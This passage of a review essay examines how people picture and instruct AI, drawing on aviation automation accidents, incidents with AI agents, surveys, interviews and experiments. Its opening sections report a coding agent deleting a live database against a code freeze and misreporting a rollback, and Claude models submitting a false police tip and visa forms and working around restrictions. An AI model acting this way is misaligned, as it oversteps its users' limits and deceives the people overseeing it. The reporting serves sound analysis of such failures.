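When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced messages saying that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These messages are weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not the explanation is true, and this agent had just given Lemkin false information about the rollback. When the Asiana pilots explained what they had believed, investigators could at least compare three separate accounts with the flight data.

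Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating developers' test databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. These are sensible remedies because they limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on it following an instruction.

There is much less public evidence for this case than for the two aircraft, and most of it is Lemkin's posts and press reports based on them. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presented the deletion as Lemkin's claim, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, uses the word "reportedly" throughout its summary.

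### Anthropic's report on Claude

On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases where its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways staff had not intended. In some cases Claude submitted sensitive forms, and in others it got past restrictions on data or tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

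In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police. Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for submitting tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description, and submitted the form without a name. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

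Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but Claude did not plainly break a rule. The people who wrote the list presumably thought it covered the serious risks. A human assistant would probably have understood, without being told, that an example task should not include lying to the police. The instructions were underspecified, and Claude acted on an interpretation that their writers would have rejected.

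The report also covered forms that Claude submitted to a government website "instead of stopping before submission", as Anderson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. If the task required Claude to stop there, Claude went beyond its instructions. The forms were 20 visa applications, one from May and 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). None had been processed when Anthropic discovered them.

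Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An agent can therefore be right about what the user wants to achieve but wrong about what the user would allow it to do, and the user's intent includes both. Anthropic did not think persistence explained the police tip. It thought Claude had probably only been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but said its assessment might change.

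Pilots usually notice an automation surprise within minutes, because the aircraft moves in the wrong direction. But Claude submitted the police tip on July 18, and Anthropic did not discover it until September 28. Philadelphia's police department called the delay "unacceptable". Like Replit, Anthropic responded partly by limiting what the agent could reach. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, and has acknowledged that training a model to behave well is not yet enough by itself.

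### When the user's model is not at fault

Better training or a simpler autothrottle might have helped the Asiana crew, and the NTSB recommended work on both. The Lion Air crew first needed to know that MCAS existed. But Lemkin already knew that his agent ignored code freezes, so teaching him about its reliability would have helped little.

Users are not responsible for everything a system does that they failed to foresee. Each of these surprises shows a fault in the user's mental model, but only in the trivial sense that a perfect model would have predicted it. When an agent breaks an explicit rule, the user has not caused the disobedience by failing to expect it. A user who does expect it has a good reason to restrict the agent's access.

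The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic's staff did not foresee how the model would fill a gap in their instructions, so their understanding of it was incomplete. But the model also interpreted the instructions badly, and it is reasonable to want a model that interprets them better. Developers now publish rules on when their models may go beyond what a user has said, in an attempt to settle such cases in advance.

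### Hindsight

Everyone who analysed these events knew how they had ended. At 500 feet, Asiana 214 was slightly above the correct path and at the correct speed. The NTSB was right that the idle engines and the rate of descent showed an unstable approach. But those two readings stood out much less to a tired crew with many other things to watch than they do to an investigator who knows that the aircraft hit a seawall half a minute later. Boeing's "numerous cues" are also easier to notice for someone who already knows which ones mattered.

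Barshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did their analysis after the accidents, but argue that designers could use the same method beforehand, by comparing a diagram of what the machine does with what the pilot can know. This is plausible, but their example doesn't prove it. They already knew which part of a very complicated aircraft to draw, whereas a designer might have had to check hundreds of harmless interactions before finding the dangerous one.

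It is also hard to know what people believed at the time. The Asiana pilots survived and could describe their expectations, but by then they knew that the autothrottle had not held the speed. For Lion Air, Barshi and colleagues had to infer the captain's thoughts from his actions and the published transcript of the cockpit recording. They offer several conclusions only as possibilities. The captain may not have been fully aware of how often he was correcting the stabiliser.

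### Which cases become known, and out of how many

Fatal airliner crashes lead to long public investigations, but a crew that makes the same mistake about the autothrottle and notices the falling speed at 1,000 feet may never tell anyone. Most of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested had gaps in their knowledge of the automation, yet crashes are very rare, so most mistaken beliefs about automation must be harmless most of the time. Accident reports cannot show what proportion of these beliefs cause harm, because they leave out the flights that landed safely.

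Which AI cases become known depends even more on who chooses to publish. Lemkin posted about his project every day to a large audience, while another user might have restored the database without telling anyone. Anthropic decided what to search for in its own records and what to disclose. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure, so the number of known cases could rise even if the models' behaviour improved. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that oversees AI, welcomed Anthropic's openness but said it showed the need for independent verification.

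Users rarely report it when an agent correctly guesses what they want, for example that they want to keep their tax records. A collection of incidents will therefore make intent inference look worse than it is, even if every report is accurate.

Two of Anthropic's other reports give the total number of cases in which something could have gone wrong, and the rates they imply differ widely. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs, or 21%. The runs were hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off.

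*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 481 million records of Claude's activity found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million. But an automatic first pass had flagged only 9.2 million of those records for signs of internet access and similar clues, and the rate among them was about one in 2.3 million. An earlier search of about 141,000 hacking evaluations had found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000, but missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of records.

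None of these rates applies to someone who asks an agent to clear out old files. To estimate that rate, researchers would need a representative sample of ordinary tasks, a definition of what counts as exceeding an instruction, and a way to find cases that users never noticed.

### Accidents that automation prevents

"Automation has made aviation safer," said Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, when the board announced its findings on Asiana 214 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). There is good reason to believe this. For example, after airlines fitted ground proximity warning systems in the 1970s, crews flew working aircraft into the ground by mistake much less often. Accident reports are badly suited to testing the claim because they don't cover the crashes that automation prevents.

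Those systems warn the crew and leave the response to them, so their success supports the use of good alerts more than the use of software that acts on a guess. Establishing how much they helped also took decades of flights, and AI agents change too quickly for any single version to build up a similar record.

The Asiana accident provides some support for automation. The airline's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off during a visual approach and then turning one back on. On flight 214, the two were never off at the same time. The NTSB found that if they had been, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and kept the aircraft at 137 knots, as all three pilots expected.

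## Surveys and interviews: what people say AI is and how they instruct it

Since 2023, researchers have asked thousands of people what AI is like, and much smaller groups how they write instructions for it. The large surveys show which comparisons are common, but little about how people act on them. Interviews provide much more detail about instructions, though nearly everyone interviewed works for a large technology company.

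### Twelve thousand metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, an online platform for survey volunteers, between May 2023 and August 2024, but missed four months because of technical problems. The samples closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. But people who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education.

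After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped most of these by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. About a tenth of the metaphors fitted none of the 20. The most common groups were:

| AI is like... | Share of metaphors |
|---|---|
| a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife | 10% |
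| a brain | 10% |
| a search engine | 9% |
| an assistant | 8% |
| a robot | 8% |
| a computer | 7% |

Smaller groups compared AI to a library (5%), a genie (4%), a child (4%), a teacher (3%), a friend (2%) and a thief (0.5%).

The "tool" and "assistant" groups, which sound like the instrument and interpreter views, together make up only 18% of the metaphors. Some answers in these groups do fit those views. One person compared AI to a scientific calculator, which needs the right input and may give an answer in the wrong format. Another compared it to a personal assistant who can take over certain tasks but sometimes makes mistakes. Many of the other metaphors have nothing to do with instructions. Comparing AI to a library, for example, describes where its answers come from. The wording of the question encouraged such answers, because participants had to give the best metaphor for "how AI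 works" rather than say what AI does with a vague request.

Even a metaphor about granting requests, such as the genie, can be hard to classify. A genie is a kind of person, but in many stories it grants wishes exactly as worded. People who chose this metaphor may have been thinking of a genie's power, unpredictability or literal obedience.

### The rise in human-like metaphors

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for anthropomorphism. They used a language model that estimates which word is likely to fill a gap in a sentence. For "AI is a teacher", the model compared how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" with how likely "it" would be. The score is

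log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)],

where P is the probability the model gives to each word. A score above zero means that a human pronoun is more likely, and the researchers counted such metaphors as anthropomorphic. "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher", so this one counts.

Anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. A different measure, based on how close the metaphors were in meaning to lists of words, showed warmth rising by 41% and competence falling by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers, search engines and mirrors became less common. The share for "tool" showed no significant trend, so the figures don't show people replacing the idea of a tool with that of an assistant. Different people answered each month, so the survey can't show that any individual changed their mind.

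If people use more human-like language for AI, it doesn't necessarily mean that more of them hold the interpreter view. "Thief" counts as a human-like metaphor, but people who call AI a thief usually mean that it copies other people's work, not that it understands their requests. Dennett's chess player can also ascribe goals to a computer without thinking of it as human.

After giving their metaphor, participants answered three questions about how much they trusted AI. Those whose metaphors were warmer or implied more competence trusted it more. Human-like metaphors were also linked to greater trust, but more weakly. Demographic details, the date of the survey and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for anthropomorphism, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Someone's metaphor is therefore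 a weak guide to how much they trust AI. The link could run in either direction, because people who already trust AI may choose warmer metaphors.

Cheng and colleagues worry that warm, human-like metaphors encourage people to trust AI too much, and suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate metaphor than "genie" or "god". This is sensible advice against overestimating what AI knows, but the word "tool" may wrongly suggest that AI follows instructions literally.

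The data end in August 2024, before AI agents came into general use, and later surveys have asked about other things. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) asked university students and staff the same core questions from 2024 to 2026, but these covered subjects such as familiarity with AI and trust in it to mark students' work. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026. It showed them a definition of an AI agent and pictures of chatbots and robots before asking any questions, which helps people who have never heard the term but means their answers don't show what they would have pictured unprompted. The 34% rise therefore describes the first year or so after ChatGPT became popular, and may have continued, stopped or reversed since.

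### Who sees a partner and who sees a tool

A survey of 155 users of ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion found that people with expertise in AI tended to see it as a partner, while those with low AI literacy tended to see it as a tool. Experienced users may have learned to get more out of these programs, or people who know little about AI may have tried only simple requests. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

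"Partner" also has a particular meaning in research on creative work. *Towards Designing Engaging and Ethical Human-Centered AI Partners for Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Rezwana, 2023) uses it for an AI that contributes to a shared product, such as a drawing or a piece of music. The partnership model overlaps with the interpreter view, but someone could hold one without the other, since a program can contribute good ideas to a drawing without working out what the other artist wants.

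Rezwana also surveyed people's mental models of ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, and compared how they saw an AI they could talk with and one they could only instruct. *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor* studied 345 people searching for products with an ordinary keyword search, AI-written summaries or a conversational agent. The type of interface significantly affected what role they thought the AI had. Someone may therefore call ChatGPT a partner and Stable Diffusion a tool because ChatGPT replies in sentences, regardless of how well they think each understands a request.

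### One project, two briefs

Asking people to write instructions gets closer to how they behave than asking them for a metaphor. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 Google employees each choose a complex project that would take a few months. The participants imagined managing a team with a new member and wrote two briefs for the project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The researchers gave them 20 minutes for each brief, varied which came first, and interviewed them afterward.

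The participants were engineers, researchers and designers with extensive experience of AI tools that work for long periods. The researchers told them that the AI was competent, that it could run code, search the internet and write documents, and that it ran on the newest AI available. During the study, that meant GPT-5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5.

The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Both kinds typically explained the project's purpose, goals and milestones. Petridis and colleagues compare the brief for the colleague to a compass, which gives a direction but leaves the route open, and the brief for the AI to railway tracks.

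One designer wanted help preparing to renovate a house in San Francisco. The brief for a colleague asked for a review of the city's building codes, regulations and possible pitfalls, and explained that the designer wanted to gain confidence and avoid common mistakes. The brief for the AI contained all of this and also listed where to look, including the building and planning departments, recent renovations in the same neighbourhood, the history of the building codes, and social media posts by people who had been through the process. In the interview, the designer said that someone who didn't know to go to the planning department would be the wrong person to hire.

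Other participants changed more than the list of sources:

| Project | Brief for the colleague | Brief for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Review research on harms from technology to disabled people | Gives the background and broad goals, and invites the colleague to set up regular meetings | Gives the same background, then a strict sequence of steps with pauses for the user's approval |
| Build a program that helps writers plan a script | Describes the idea and offers it as "inspiration only" | Leaves out the motivation, and specifies an example conversation and a list of outputs |
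| Explore a new product | Welcomes the colleague to the team and explains why the work matters | Adds a daily report, rules on tone and an instruction to ask when unsure |

All 16 participants told the AI in detail what to produce. Eight also told it which sources to use, and seven set conditions under which it had to stop and report.

### A literal executor that also guesses

Participants said that current AI follows the letter of an instruction but misses its spirit. Petridis and colleagues call such an AI a "literal executor". One engineer worried that an AI told simply to "use a database" might pick a powerful system that would be very hard to maintain, while a colleague would understand that the project needed something simpler. Participants expected people to be interpretive partners who would work out unwritten requirements and question a plan that made no sense.

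This suggests that participants saw AI as an instrument and people as interpreters, but the phrase "literal executor" captures only part of what they believed about AI. They thought it was poor at inferring intent and too willing to act anyway. They complained that an AI would "steamroll right ahead", and one said that when it met an ambiguity, it would choose one direction and "go all in on it". An ambiguous instruction has no single literal meaning, so a system that does this is guessing what the user wants and acting on the guess without asking. In terms of Horvitz's rule, its threshold for acting is too low.

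The briefs also differed in length for reasons unrelated to interpretation. Participants saw a colleague's attention as scarce and valuable. One said they would not give a person 5,000 files at once, while another would happily give an AI every file they had ever written. Some of the extra words in the AI's briefs were there because participants didn't mind burdening it. Briefs for colleagues also contained encouragement and questions about what interested them, because colleagues, unlike an AI, need a reason to care about a project.

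The task may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants knew they were writing one version for a person and another for an AI, which encouraged them to make the two different. A comparison between people who each wrote only one brief would avoid this problem. The instructions to the AI were also not always rigid. The designer's brief asked the AI to go as broad as possible and to include anything else it thought would be needed, which leaves much to its judgement. Another participant told the AI never to make assumptions, but also to explore as broadly as it saw fit. That participant's brief for a colleague did not include this permission, presumably because a colleague wouldn't need it.

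### The mixture people wanted

The ideal AI participants described had much of what they valued in a colleague. It would help them write the brief, point out ambiguities, and object if the plan was based on a mistake. The engineer with the database wished the AI would stop and ask what he really wanted. Others hoped it would remember the project over time and make connections they had missed.

Participants also wanted to correct the AI while it worked. One compared giving it a long task to sending commands to a Mars rover, where it takes many minutes to find out that you pressed the wrong button. Some added check-ins partly to slow the AI down so they could keep up with it. Shneiderman's argument for small, reversible steps applies here, although these users gave instructions in ordinary words and didn't want to do every step themselves.

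But they did not want to treat the AI as a person. They liked being able to give it blunt instructions and large amounts of material without having to motivate it, thank it or worry about offending it. One said that the same directness with a colleague might sound like badgering. Participants wanted a system that interprets requests as a good colleague would but is as easy to command as a tool. These wishes are compatible because a system can understand what someone wants without needing to be treated politely, even if the two traits usually go together in people.

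Petridis and colleagues suggest three features for such a system:

- **Rough drafts.** The AI might write one paragraph of a literature review, or an outline of its themes, so that the user can correct the direction early.
- **Test runs.** It might carry out the whole review on only a few papers, which would reveal, for example, that it cannot open an important archive.
- **Agreed check-ins.** The user and the AI would settle beforehand which milestones and which kinds of uncertainty justify an interruption.

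A rough draft can help establish what a user wants, as a clarifying question does. It is often easier to respond to than a direct question, because people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. But a draft takes time to read, and a polished one could persuade users to accept a direction they wouldn't have chosen.

The study did not test these features, and nobody carried out any of the projects, so it can't show whether an AI would have done better work with the longer briefs than with the colleague's version. The participants' caution is worth taking seriously because they were drawing on past experience with similar tools. But people can easily credit a detailed prompt for a success that a shorter one would also have achieved.

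### Rules for coding agents

Programmers often keep a file of standing rules for their coding agent, which the agent receives with each request. These rules are useful evidence because programmers write them for real work, not for a researcher. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, collected 91 such files, each from a different project at a large technology company. They analysed 15 by hand and used a language model to label the rules in the rest. In a check on five files, about 94% of the model's labels were correct, and the model found about 91% of the labels it should have.

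Many rules limited the agent to exactly what the user had asked for, such as by requiring it to leave certain code alone, make the smallest possible change, or avoid unrelated work. Others required it to infer what the user meant. In one file, for example, if a user asked for a test without describing it, the agent had to try to work out what to test from the test's name. Some rules covered asking the user questions. One required the agent to offer two to four possible answers with each question, and to ask only when it couldn't find the answer with its own tools. Another required it to challenge ambiguous or poor requests and suggest something better.

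These rules resemble a manually written version of Horvitz's threshold. Programmers generally let the agent guess when little was at stake, and told it to stop and ask when an action was risky or when it lacked information. Dong and colleagues see this as a continuing adjustment between treating the agent as a tool and as a partner.

The rules also show why detailed instructions are ambiguous evidence of what someone believes. A system that did only what it was told would not need a rule against unrelated changes, so whoever wrote that rule presumably expected the agent to do more than they had asked, perhaps because it already had. Some people add detail because they think an AI is too literal and will leave gaps unfilled, while others add it because they think the AI takes too many liberties and will fill the gaps its own way. The resulting files could look much the same. The Compass study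 has the same problem, since a long brief full of conditions fits either belief, and some participants seem to have held both.

### Expertise and the type of work

Dong and colleagues also interviewed 15 software engineers, most of whom used AI agents for work every day, and asked them to compare agents with junior developers. The engineers faulted both for tending to start work before understanding its wider purpose. They considered this a phase that a junior developer would grow out of, but a technical limitation in an AI. They expected people to learn by asking questions and watching their colleagues, and agents to improve only if users wrote better instructions.

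One engineer called AI "more of a tool" and would not yet trust it to think through a problem for the user. But several engineers were disappointed that it didn't behave more like a colleague. One had expected it to present two options, explain the advantages of each and ask which to choose. Another wanted it to learn from their comments on 1,500 earlier code changes. Calling AI a tool was partly a judgement about its current performance, which these engineers would have been glad to revise.

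A third part of the research looked at people using an AI to build prototypes of new apps, from professional developers to hobbyists with little coding experience. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, 488 described how the AI should behave rather than just giving it a task. Some of these users gave exact steps, as the engineers did, but many left the important choices to the AI. They asked for a design "like Apple's", or told the AI that it was an expert designer whose work young people loved. They also asked it to explain its decisions more often than the engineers did in their rules.

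Dong and colleagues conclude that whether people treat AI as a tool or a partner depends on their situation. People treat the AI as an expert or tutor when they know less than it does about a task, and as a tool or, at best, a junior partner when they know more. This is plausible and would explain why the same person might give an agent strict rules for code they know well but ask it to take charge of a design.

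The study doesn't quite show this, because the rules and the prompts came from different people using different products. The engineers also faced higher stakes, since a mistake in a company's code can affect many users, while a hobbyist can throw a failed prototype away. Either this or the difference in expertise could explain the result. Users may also tell an AI that it is an expert just to get better answers, without believing it.

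Dong and colleagues were mainly discussing expertise in the task, while the survey of ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion users found that experts in AI leaned towards partnership, so the two findings need not conflict. Someone experienced with AI who knows nothing about graphic design could treat the system as a partner both because they know AI well and because they don't know the task.

### A team of experts made of software parts

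Better evidence that one person can hold both views comes from a study of multi-agent tools, in which several AI agents divide up a task and pass work to one another. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 Microsoft employees who both built and used such tools. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other roles, such as product management and design. They used the tools for tasks such as writing newsletters and checking suspicious emails.

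Many participants compared the agents to a team of experts, with a product manager, an engineer and a designer each contributing different skills. Others described them as software. One participant said the system worked best when each agent was like a very small function, with a single input and "a very predictable output".

Some participants used both kinds of description. One compared the agents to the trades on a building site, to the front and back offices of a business, and to a personal shopper in a large store, but also called each agent an "intelligent component" with a limited set of skills and tools. The participant who wanted predictable outputs accepted that agents would be less predictable if they could act more freely. These people may have had good reason to use both descriptions, since comparing agents to people helps in deciding who should do what, and comparing them to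 software helps in limiting what can go wrong.

The image of a human team does not always imply the interpreter view either. A "reviewer" agent may just have a narrow job that the user has spelled out. Several participants, particularly technical ones, preferred to divide up the work themselves to make the results more reliable. Others let the agents coordinate on their own. In both arrangements, an early error could spread as one agent's output became the next agent's input. Participants also described agents getting stuck in loops until a person noticed.

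Naik and colleagues developed their four main themes about how people picture these systems from seven participants' answers, so the study provides good examples but can't show how common each picture is. It does show that a survey that makes people choose between "tool" and "partner" could record a firm preference that they don't have.

### Early adopters and everyone else

The Google and Microsoft participants and the 15 engineers total only 44 people, and all of them knew far more about AI than most users do. Petridis and colleagues defend studying experienced users by arguing that they meet problems early that others will meet later. That is a good reason to study them when a technology is new, but a weaker reason to expect others to respond in the same way. A professional who has seen an agent waste an afternoon may write a page of conditions, while a first-time user may type a single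 sentence.

Their workplace also affected what they asked for. One participant assumed that agents and their time were free, and designed a project in which several pairs of agents would compete for the best result. Petridis and colleagues point out that a large technology company hides the cost of computing from its staff. People who pay for each task would have more reason to keep it short, and to object when an agent takes the wrong approach.

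Naik and colleagues studied only Microsoft staff. They had hoped to include developers from Reddit and Discord communities, but when they contacted 18 people who had answered an earlier survey, only one replied. The metaphor survey covered a broad sample of the public but had no instruction-writing task. It also recorded only whether people had used certain chatbots and image generators, not AI built into other products such as search engines. Together, these studies cannot show whether an ordinary person who calls AI a tool instructs it differently from one who calls it an assistant. Records of how people work with agents are better suited to that question, though they usually don't include what those people believed.

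### Beliefs formed on weaker models

All of these beliefs also come from experience with older systems. The metaphor survey began two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and newer models have surpassed all three that Petridis and colleagues named. Users don't necessarily change how they think of AI when a developer updates the model. Some of Hoefer's participants, for example, applied habits they had learned from Siri to a more capable program.

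Someone with this outdated picture will waste time spelling out what a newer model would infer. They may also get worse results if their detailed steps prevent the model from using a better method. But relaxing too soon is also risky. Petridis and colleagues expect users to move from railway tracks towards a compass as successful drafts and test runs build their trust. Good guesses on easy tasks could also build trust without showing how the system behaves on difficult ones, as seems to have happened to drivers in Nkusi and colleagues' study.

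Petridis and colleagues expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as models get better at inferring intent, but check-ins may remain necessary for longer. Several participants admitted that people often don't know clearly what they want when a project begins. The designer renovating a house may not know whether to move a wall until the research shows what the city allows and what it would cost. However well a model infers intent, it will still need to ask the user about choices like that one.

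## Experiments that change what users believe about a system

Interviews can show that people who call AI a partner instruct it differently from people who call it a tool, but not that the belief causes the difference. Experimenters can test this by telling randomly assigned groups different things about the same system. If the groups then behave differently, what they were told is probably the cause. In most such experiments, it has been fairly easy to change what people believe about a system but much harder to change how well they use it.

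### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s, the Stanford researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves studied whether people treat computers as they treat one another. In one experiment, described in *Mobile Health Interventions*, a computer taught people facts and tested them. They then rated its performance on the same computer, on a different computer in another room, or on paper. People gave higher ratings when they used the same computer, as if they didn't want to be rude to it. Interviewed afterwards, they denied being polite. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), other experiments found that people applied gendered expectations to computers and favoured a computer on their own team.

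Here too, behaviour is poor evidence of belief, because someone can be polite to a program while thinking of it as a machine that does exactly what it is told.

Reeves and Nass thought people's social response to computers was automatic. As *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* explains, only humans had shown rich social behaviour for thousands of years, so the brain learned to treat social cues as human. If so, the effect should persist as people get used to computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* argues that it has not persisted. The original participants used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. Later studies that found the effect also used devices that were new to people, such as a talking navigation system in 2005.

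If this argument is right, the effect should be weaker now that chatbots are familiar, but chatbots also give far stronger social cues than a 1990s tutoring program did. The early experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, so they can't establish how people respond to a program that remembers them.

### Teaching people how a music recommender works

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether understanding a system helps people get what they want from it. They gave 62 people AuPair, an internet radio program, for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, then corrected it by rating songs, saying that a song was too mellow, or telling it to prefer or avoid music with certain descriptions.

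All participants had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. Thirty of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it calculated the similarity between artists from the words people used about them. Someone who knows this can see why "Merseybeat" should be more useful for choosing a station's music than "oldies", which fits too many artists.

People who received the extra lesson scored higher on questions about AuPair, both immediately and five days later. The other group's scores did not improve significantly with use, but their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the taught group's. Like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator, they could feel well informed when they were not.

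However, the taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists. Kulesza and colleagues emphasise instead that people whose understanding improved most during the five days found adjusting the program more worthwhile. This is only a weak correlation, with improvement explaining 7% of the variation. People who enjoyed AuPair may have paid more attention to it and so learned more.

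The lesson may also have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose in 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and 16 of the 32 who didn't. The paper compared the 22 with an even split, which overstates the evidence. If the lesson had no effect, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur about 6% of the time.

### One chatbot, several metaphors

A designer can also change expectations with a few words. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told people that a travel chatbot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and gave a fifth group no description. Each of the 140 participants in this experiment used the chatbot to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. The chatbot was actually one of five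 customer-support workers, who did not know which description each participant had seen.

A separate group of 80 people saw only a description and said how likely they were to try the chatbot. The descriptions that attracted people beforehand led to worse ratings afterwards:

| Average rating out of 5 | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Before use: likely to try it | 1.50 | 2.95 |
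| After use: usable | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| After use: willing to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| After use: willing to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People probably judged the chatbot against what they had expected. They would be pleasantly surprised if a chatbot described as a toddler could book flights, but disappointed if one described as a professional didn't know about checked luggage. In a further experiment with 120 people, the benefit of low expectations came almost entirely from the toddler description, and describing the chatbot as a middle schooler or a young student helped much less.

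Khadpe and colleagues found that people exchanged more words with a chatbot whose description suggested warmth (101 on average, compared with 82), but found no significant differences in the kinds of words used. Beliefs about a chatbot may still affect how people instruct it. Everyone in the study had the same tightly specified task, and counting types of words wouldn't show whether someone had spelled out a condition or left the chatbot to guess it.

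### Machine, tool or companion

Later work on language models found a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one of three short videos based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, one presented them as tools for certain tasks, and one presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own.

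The companion video led people to credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The effect was small, with ratings averaging 2.76 out of 7 against 2.40 in the other groups. But people who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). In Cheng and colleagues' survey, people who used warmer metaphors for AI trusted it more, but the experiment suggests that presenting AI as a companion does not by itself produce that trust.

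People who watched the machine or tool video were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. They scored 5.15 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video. Thinking of AI as an instrument may make people feel more in control, but nobody tested whether they could control it better.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample and also tested behaviour. The 604 participants answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of written responses from a fictional model called Theta. Half the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that diving was completely banned there.

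People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen and even if they had seen none. But the machine video made them somewhat warier of contradictions. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for inconsistent ones, while among people who had watched the machine video it fell from 87% to 57%. This wariness helps only when a mistake is visible. People agreed with wrong answers at least as often as with right ones, because the questions were too obscure for them to recognize the errors.

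### A writing assistant that made mistakes on purpose

Some mistakes are visible, and Rismani and colleagues expected a better understanding of the system to help people catch them. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job at a fictional company. When participants pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue, and they could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. They could also type instructions in a separate box. The researchers had a language model add one grammatical or spelling error to two of every five suggestions.

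Beforehand, 24 participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional model of it. The other 24 watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated suggestions, meant to give them a structural model. The second group averaged 6.1 correct answers out of 7 on questions about the assistant, compared with 5.2 for the first group, so the added explanation had improved their understanding.

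The structural group did not write better letters than the functional group. Grammarly, a program that checks writing, found significantly more errors per word in the structural group's letters, a moderately large difference of 0.67 standard deviations. The structural group also accepted more flawed suggestions, about 3.3 per 300 words compared with 1.8 in the functional group. Flawed suggestions made up 23% of those it accepted, compared with 15% in the functional group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Two researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no significant differences between the groups.

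The structural group did rate the assistant as easier to use, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.9, but the difference did not meet the stricter threshold for significance that the researchers had set to allow for asking several questions. Ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly.

### Did understanding make the writers too trusting?

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural group may have trusted the assistant too much. Understanding how it worked may have made it seem more competent and led people to check it less. They offer this only as a plausible interpretation, which is wise because their own data give it mixed support.

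They did not measure trust directly. The closest measure was how strongly participants agreed that the suggestions were free of errors. Both groups largely disagreed, with average ratings of 2.1 and 1.7 out of 5. According to the interviews, everyone had noticed the mistakes. If people had accepted suggestions at random, about 40% of those they took would have contained an error, so both groups were avoiding most of the errors.

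The structural group did not request significantly more suggestions, accept a significantly larger share of them, or edit them less, all of which might be expected of a group that overtrusted the assistant. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed. Of the suggestions the functional group accepted, 22% were flawed, compared with 11% for the structural group. Eight people are too few to show much, but the reversal is a reason for caution.

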